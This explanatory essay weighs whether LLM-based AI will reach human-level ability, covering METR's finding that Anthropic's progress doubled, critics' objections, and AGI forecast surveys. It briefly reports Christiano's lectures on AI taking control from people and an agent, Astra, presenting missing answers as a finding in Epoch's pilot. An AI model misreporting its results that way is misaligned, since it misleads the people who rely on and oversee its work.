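- c is the number of ECI points gained as algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

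With these values, s must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would require about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points, and the fourfold figure is probably too high because people tend to overrate such gains. The researchers conclude that the loop was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more.

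Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared research decisions by Claude and by its own staff, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model can write many unnecessary ones. The comparison of decisions is more interesting, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people usually expect to keep doing themselves.

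Limited computing power could slow even very capable automated researchers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A thousand automated researchers would have to share those chips, however good their ideas were. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If it can improve only a procedure that accounts for half the cost of training, even making that procedure free would only halve the total.

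Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad ability across the economy. An acceleration could be confined to mathematics, coding and similar fields where work is easy to check, but the capability premise requires broad ability. A narrow system might still discover a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, which would spread the acceleration to other fields.

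### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining unreleased models' scores, and published its results in November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess was that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though it considered that number very uncertain.

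The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the question much further. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others go faster.

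In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain for the company would suggest that something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, was limiting research.

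METR's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, because AI could double the pace of progress once and the pace might then stay at the new level. A self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. METR also learned that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and that little research was fully autonomous so far.

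Adding the doubled pace to the four-month trend in time horizons would count some of AI's effect twice, because researchers were already using AI during part of the period the trend covers.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano drew a much stronger conclusion in Toronto that month. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human judgements and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. His three Hinton Lectures were mainly about the danger of AI systems taking control from people, and in the second he explained why he thinks their abilities could soon jump.

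He pointed to the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance projects, on which scores had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also said that AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, but described the data behind the estimate as low-confidence, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

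In an interview the following week, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant AI systems much better than people at almost everything, which would more than satisfy the capability premise. He said that the METR report and recent results in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind, and that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress (quoted in thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

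The freelance evidence is more relevant to paid work, but the figure of about 40% closely matches the score Anthropic reported for its own Fable 5.2. The mathematical evidence is impressive but transfers less well to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, whereas testing a proposed improvement in how large models are trained requires training one. Christiano's numbers are a well-informed person's judgement, not the output of a model that others can check. They are a good reason to take a very early date seriously, but they offer only weak support for expecting one.

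### Limits that fell

Many people who expect LLMs to reach human level also cite critics' failed predictions. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer such questions.

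The second example is François Chollet's original ARC puzzles. When he helped launch the ARC Prize in June 2024, GPT-4o scored about 5%, and the organisers said that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

Larger models with better training were enough to answer LeCun's question, but that approach did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for years, until OpenAI added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Chollet could fairly say that a new idea had been necessary. His example supports the view that researchers find ways around obstacles, which is different from the view that the existing method will overcome them by itself.

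The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a particular question that LLMs will never answer, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs have no limits. People remember the limits that LLMs overcame because each success made news, while persistent weaknesses attract little attention. Critics also have to state a limit as a test before anyone can see LLMs overcome it, and a model may pass the test without having the ability the critics had in mind. Ten months after o3's success with the puzzles, the best agent still failed nearly all the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

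Optimists have also been wrong. Herbert Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1985. Today's forecasters are better placed than he was because they have measured trends to extend, but those trends are mostly in tasks that a computer can score. Some weaknesses have also persisted despite large gains elsewhere. For example, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store long-term memories.

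## The case that it will not

GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not store long-term memories because an LLM's parameters do not change after training. Some critics think this weakness alone will keep LLMs out of most jobs for years. Others point to what LLMs learn from, how they generalise or what they cost. One group of researchers claims to have proved that no practical method of learning from data can produce a human-like mind.

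### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in June 2025 that continual learning was "a huge bottleneck". People become valuable at work because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and improve a little every day. An LLM does not do this in any lasting way, so Patel concluded that it could not replace most office workers, however able it was on the first day. He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next beginner written instructions, which would never be good enough to teach someone to play.

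Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, held a similar view. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work" and put AGI about a decade away, partly because nobody could tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Within three months he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Agents had evidently become very useful to programmers without learning on the job. But Karpathy still advised people to "watch them like a hawk", because agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. A junior programmer might stop doing this after being corrected, but an agent's user has to keep correcting it.

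Patel himself gives the main reply in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. If a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, could hold those six months, the model could learn the job without any change to its parameters. Somebody who hears or reads 150 words a minute for six months of 40-hour weeks takes in over 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. Several models released since 2025 accept only about a million. Screens and drawings would take up far more room than words. In the standard design, a model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context twelve times as long needs about 144 times as many comparisons.

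Storing notes is a cheaper way for an AI system to retain what it learns. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did much better with software that preserved its reasoning and condensed the record of the game. Notes can easily record that a supplier invoices twice, but they are less useful for a skill that nobody can put into words, as Patel argued with his saxophone example.

Developers could instead keep training the model after release. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which improving one skill can damage others because they share the same parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's concern, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

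Some experimental evidence supports Amodei. In 2024 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues gave ordinary networks 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on a new task fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% at the end, because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. The researchers largely prevented this with continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of the least-used units. Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. However, the experiment measured how well networks learned new tasks rather than how well they remembered old ones, and the networks were tiny compared with an LLM.

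Patel therefore predicts a delay, since he expects somebody to solve the problem. Neither he nor Karpathy has given a reason why the solution could not be an LLM with something added.

### Work that is hard to check or repeat

Management and care work mostly lack the automatic checks that make reinforcement learning so effective in mathematics and programming. Some critics infer that progress will stay concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answer, and that the best-known benchmark scores mislead people about AI's ability in other fields.

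Patel argues that automatic checking is not enough. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet agents have been slow to improve at using ordinary websites and applications. He thinks one underrated reason is that the work must also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A developer can duplicate a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Companies build imitations of popular applications for agents to practise on, which takes a lot of labour. Building an imitation company for an agent to practise managing would be harder still. A manager who reorganises a department may wait a year for the result, and cannot repeat the year with a different plan.

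Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw a contradiction in the industry's behaviour. Developers were paying other firms to build practice environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be wasted effort if AI were about to learn as people do, since employees don't need to practise using every program before their first day. A developer could answer that the practice is worth paying for even if it is useful for only a year or two.

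The optimists' better answer is that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other work. Training on millions of these tasks might teach a model to persist, recover from errors and deal with ambiguity, which is useful in any job. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index support this answer, because they show agents improving at projects such as animations and floor plans, which a computer cannot easily judge. Where no automatic check exists, a second model can score the work, but this trains the first to produce whatever the second model scores highly, and the second model may be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's was.

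The gap between AI's performance on checkable and uncheckable work may still widen. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. Karpathy described the same unevenness in October 2026. He said that AI could now do in weeks some highly technical work that would have taken very experienced people years, but that "the majority of professionals still see only a modest uplift" (quoted in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*). Part of that difference exists because few people can use the most advanced systems. Mathematics scores do not show that AI can manage a care home, but agents' progress on freelance projects makes it unlikely that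 the gains will stay within mathematics and code.

### Human text and experience

Sutton's objection is more basic. He thinks intelligence means pursuing goals and learning from what happens. A model that predicts text learns what a person would say next, and it gets no correction from events in the world if that person was wrong. He also holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which he calls the big world hypothesis. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and must keep updating its approximation as it works. He calls training on synthetic data, which other models generate, "a big mistake". He says LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, though this is a figure of speech, not a measurement. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so he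 now has a commercial interest in that approach.

One reply is that LLMs stopped learning only from human text some time ago. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing itself, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Sutton can answer that Go and competition mathematics are closed problems in which success can be judged perfectly, that the learning stops when the model is released, and that his hypothesis is about everything else. An accountant deals with new tax rules, new clients and a finance director who has started hiding losses, and no simulator will include them all. This is a good argument for learning after release, but a weaker one against starting with text, because reinforcement learning depends on pretraining for its first successes.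 An agent that had to learn bookkeeping purely by trial and error would do serious harm to many clients before it earned its first reward.

Learning from experience might even suit machines better than people. If a thousand copies of an agent worked for a day and pooled what they had learned, each would have nearly three years' experience by evening. Patel complains that developers throw away their most valuable data, namely what happens when their models do real work.

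### The physical world

Yann LeCun's objection is also about prediction. People and animals choose actions by imagining the consequences, which requires a model of how the world behaves. Text omits so much about objects that LeCun expects a system trained mainly on text to lack such a model and plan badly. In 2023 he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models.

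To support the argument, he estimates that by the age of four, a child's eyes have sent the brain roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, as much data as all the text used to train a very large LLM. This assumes about 16,000 waking hours and about 2 megabytes a second. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, and people born blind grow up intelligent without it.

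LeCun has also argued that errors compound over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 5,000 tokens stays on course less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but models trained by reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back. That is one reason they can now complete tasks that, by LeCun's calculation, they would almost always fail.

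His own approach has produced modest results in robotics. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, so it does not have to predict details such as the exact movement of leaves. After training, it could plan simple actions, such as picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data.

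A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests that video alone would not be enough. Its chapter on embodied AI (robots and other AI systems with bodies) argues that a system that only watches cannot learn how to act, because it never sees the effects of its own decisions. The chapter nevertheless reports "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied AI matching or exceeding people.

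The objection is somewhat weaker now that developers train LLMs on images and sound as well as text. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a simulated robotics test. The objection also counts less against the capability premise than against the no-remaining-work premise. Architects and product designers need a sense of how solid objects fit together, and agents have often done badly at such projects, but a tax adviser needs very little of that sense.

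### Approximation and generalisation

In the 1990s Gary Marcus trained a small neural network to repeat any binary number it received, but he trained it only on even numbers. It failed on odd numbers because even binary numbers end in 0, so it had never learned to produce a 1 in the last place. A child who understood the rule "say the same thing back" would have had no difficulty.

Marcus has made the same basic argument ever since. Neural networks approximate the examples they have seen, and the approximation can break down on cases that differ from them. Real-world work keeps producing such cases. A network that has learned an approximation instead of the rule will therefore fail unpredictably, and more data will only move the failures elsewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, coined the word "epistemia" for one result, in which a model says what sounds plausible instead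 of weighing evidence. Sutskever, a leading developer of LLMs, said in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing" (quoted by Patel).

In 2025, researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The method is the same for any number of discs, but a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with small stacks but failed completely with larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that the models failed because they had to print every move and ran out of room. When he asked instead for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote one.

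Both findings can be true, because a model that cannot reliably follow a rule for thousands of steps may still be able to write a program that does. Most people could not recite 32,767 moves either. An employer would accept the program, so failures of this kind are weak evidence against the capability premise. Failures that no program can catch, such as Astra presenting missing answers as a finding in Epoch's pilot experiment, are more serious.

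In 2026, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can't go far beyond their training data. But the leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and an LLM that writes and runs programs already does this in part. If such combinations reach human level, he will have been right that LLMs alone were not enough, but workers' jobs will be no safer than if LLMs had reached it alone.

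### Data, money and power

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that more computing power makes models better but doubts that developers can keep paying for it. In a series of essays in 2025, he pointed out that a model learns very little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. A model learning to predict text typically gets two or three bits of information from every token, while a model that attempts a problem and learns only whether it succeeded gets at most one bit for the whole attempt. If the attempt took 10,000 tokens, that is less than 1/20,000 as much information per token.

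Ord then compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1. He estimated that a gain requiring 100 times as much reasoning at run time would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning if achieved through training instead. Early increases in this training were cheap because developers had started from almost nothing. Once it cost as much as pretraining, each further multiplication would be very expensive. Longer reasoning does not avoid the expense, because the customer pays for it at every use. Ord has also asked whether the cost of running agents is rising along with the length of the tasks they can do, which would weaken the cost premise.

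However, the number of bits a model receives is only a rough guide to their value. The few bits that R1-Zero received about its answers greatly improved its results in mathematics, while far more bits about the wording of web pages would have made little difference.

Epoch had already examined the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits. Epoch estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032, though images, video and synthetic data could extend the supply. These estimates cover what is possible, not what investors will pay for. Epoch also partly agreed with Ord, noting in May 2025 that reinforcement learning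 had been growing about tenfold every few months and could continue at that rate for only a year or so before reaching the overall limit on computing power.

Epoch has a stronger answer on run-time cost. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Ord is concerned with the best performance available at each date, which may keep getting more expensive, while Epoch measured the cost of a fixed level. Human ability is a fixed level, so if a machine can do a job even at a very high price, that price is likely to fall quickly.

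No slowdown had appeared in the scores by the autumn of 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. A shortage of money or electricity could still slow progress, but that would delay human-level AI without ruling it out, because chips and algorithms would continue to improve.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a machine could in principle do it. But they claim to prove that creating such a machine by learning from data is intractable, which means that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough.

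They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

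- s is a situation, drawn at random from a distribution D, and n is the number of bits needed to describe it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s.
- |B(s)|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If a person might do 10 of 100 possible things, it is 10%.
- ε(n) is a small margin above guessing. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

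Dr Ingenia only has to find a program that does slightly better than guessing, and she only has to succeed some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if even this is intractable, building a human-like mind in the real world must be harder still.

The proof works by linking her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone supplies examples of an input x, which is a string of n bits, and an output y, which is a single bit. They also promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size always predicts y correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in the theory of computation. The steps are:

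1. Suppose that a fast method M for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give its examples to M as if x were a situation and y a person's behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program does clearly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
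6. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So M cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and some of those look like the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Human behaviour is much more orderly: chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write in sentences. A method could fail completely on coded strings and still learn human behaviour well. The proof establishes only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

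Guerzhoy shows that nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being about people. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for these photographs" would prove that image recognition is intractable too, yet programs have learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning methods that suit their subject, as some networks suit images. Some human behaviour is unpredictable, such as the messages people encrypt with a secret key, but failing to predict those would hardly show that a machine lacked human intelligence. Learning human behaviour may still be intractable. No one has shown otherwise, and Guerzhoy does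 not claim to.

van Rooij and colleagues also make a claim about existing systems, which they call "decoys" that fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. For written language this looks wrong. LLMs predict the next token far better than a blind guess among the tens of thousands available. And a repaired proof would still concern machines that behave like people. The capability premise needs machines that do people's work, and a program can prepare correct accounts without making any of the choices a human accountant would make along the way.

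### Barrier, delay or a change of method

Only van Rooij and colleagues predict a permanent barrier to human-level AI in practice. The other critics expect it to arrive, but late, or think it needs a different method. Most of the methods they suggest could still include an LLM.

| Objection | Prediction | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| No learning on the job | Delay | Much longer contexts, or training that continues after release, added to an LLM |
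| No model of the physical world | LLMs alone will fail | A world model trained on video and action, perhaps with an LLM for language |
| Learning from text, not experience | LLMs as now trained will fail | Agents that learn throughout their working lives; Sutton doubts an LLM is the place to start |
| Poor generalisation | LLMs alone will stay unreliable | LLMs combined with explicit rules and programs |
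| Progress only where answers are checkable | Delay in other work | Skills that transfer, or better ways to score such work |
| Data, money and power | Delay | Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms |
| Intractability | Permanent barrier in practice | A flaw in the proof, which Guerzhoy appears to have found |

The distinction also affects how to read a survey that sceptics often cite, which AAAI published in March 2025 with its report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. On another question, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with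 human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position.

The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities and about a fifth of them students. The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with bodies.

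The answers are good evidence that researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but they do not show how long researchers thought those ideas would take to find. Somebody who expected an LLM with continual learning to become an AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely", because adding continual learning is not scaling up, and so could somebody who thought AGI was a century away. The respondents also answered before GPT-5, the Remote Labor Index or ARC-AGI-3 existed.

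## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Published forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to the end of the century. Many of the early dates come from people who build AI. In September 2026, Shane Legg was still "comfortable" giving a 50% chance that minimal AGI, a machine about as capable as the average person, would arrive by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

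Surveys of larger groups mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 but were based on answers from December 2024. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about AGI that use different tests.

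| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029, no probability given | None reported |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes four fairly narrow tests | Median August 2028 | None |
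| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
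| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 | None |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by then. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

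### How definitions move the dates

Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Counting from 2028, that means 2031 to 2034. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis used a similarly high standard, requiring a system that had physical skill and could produce a theory like Einstein's or a new genre of art. He thought it was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. Their headline dates that winter were years apart, but they largely agreed about when a machine would match the best human minds.

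Hassabis has since changed his forecast to 2030, give or take a year, and then to 2028 or 2029. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the January forecast with the one for 2030, agreed with the January one and predicted no AGI this decade. If Hassabis still means the same thing by AGI, his forecast has shifted by several years within one year. He has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, so his public dates may be partly advocacy.

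The median dates for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, which shows how much a single requirement can matter. The weaker question requires a system to hold a convincing typed conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one adds further requirements, including assembling a model car from its instructions. A system that did all the world's desk work might still fail to meet them if it lacked robotic hands capable of assembling the car.

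### Every task, or every occupation

The largest gap in the table comes from a single 2023 survey by AI Impacts. It asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and at lower cost than human workers, without help. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and at lower cost than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

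The researchers placed full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, an order that seems impossible. A surgeon's job, like any other, consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do the job too. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and should be at least as likely by any given year.

The dates in the new survey are 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap has shrunk to 56 years, and AI Impacts still does not know why it is so large. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* confirms that the two questions went to different people, so the gap does not mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. But both groups came from the same population, so their answers should have been compatible.

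Statistical processing did not create the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. These are the median answers:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
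| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

One of several explanations Grace and colleagues considered is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or bans. This can explain only a small part of the gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original analysis, the chance for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the chance for tasks has passed 50%. If d is the probability of a disruption, the chance for occupations should be at least 50% × (1 − d), so d would have to be at least 60% for that chance to be as low as 20%. Few AI researchers are likely to think a disruption serious enough to stop AI is more probable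 than not.

A second explanation is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, researchers estimated dates for particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation harder to imagine than reading only the words "every task". Respondents may also have thought of tasks as desk work and of occupations as including physical work, although the wording makes no such distinction.

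Respondents may instead have answered a question about adoption. AI Impacts asked whether machines could be built, regardless of whether anyone used them. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the occupation forecast requires "economic deployment". If specialists read it that way, busy respondents may have too. Legg drew the same distinction in 2024, when he expected AGI soon but called its practical deployment "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

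The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the respondents did not think the question through. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he asks whether they really expect machines that do everything better than people to exist for generations without taking over the jobs. The machines would also be doing the AI research during that time. His suspicion fits the size of the gap better than any one difference in wording. AI Impacts could test it by asking the same people both questions.

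Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers and gets a median of 2073. That is a fair summary if both groups were predicting the same event, but much less useful if one group was thinking about adoption. He also found that the task date had received far more publicity than the occupation date. The widely reported forecast of human-level AI in the 2040s therefore leaves out the later occupation date, which is inconsistent with it.

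### Who answers, and how the question is put

The raw answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked for a year, the median researcher put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 20 years away, but when asked for probabilities under the same definition, the median researcher gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40.

Individual researchers disagree even more. On Adamczewski's combined measure, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Readers can therefore mistake a median date for a consensus.

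For the new survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. These researchers have early access to unreleased models, so their absence may make the median too late, but they also have an incentive to believe in their employer's product. The superforecasters have neither the early access nor the incentive, and their date of 2047 is close to the experts' 2050, so the panel's late dates do not simply reflect academic caution.

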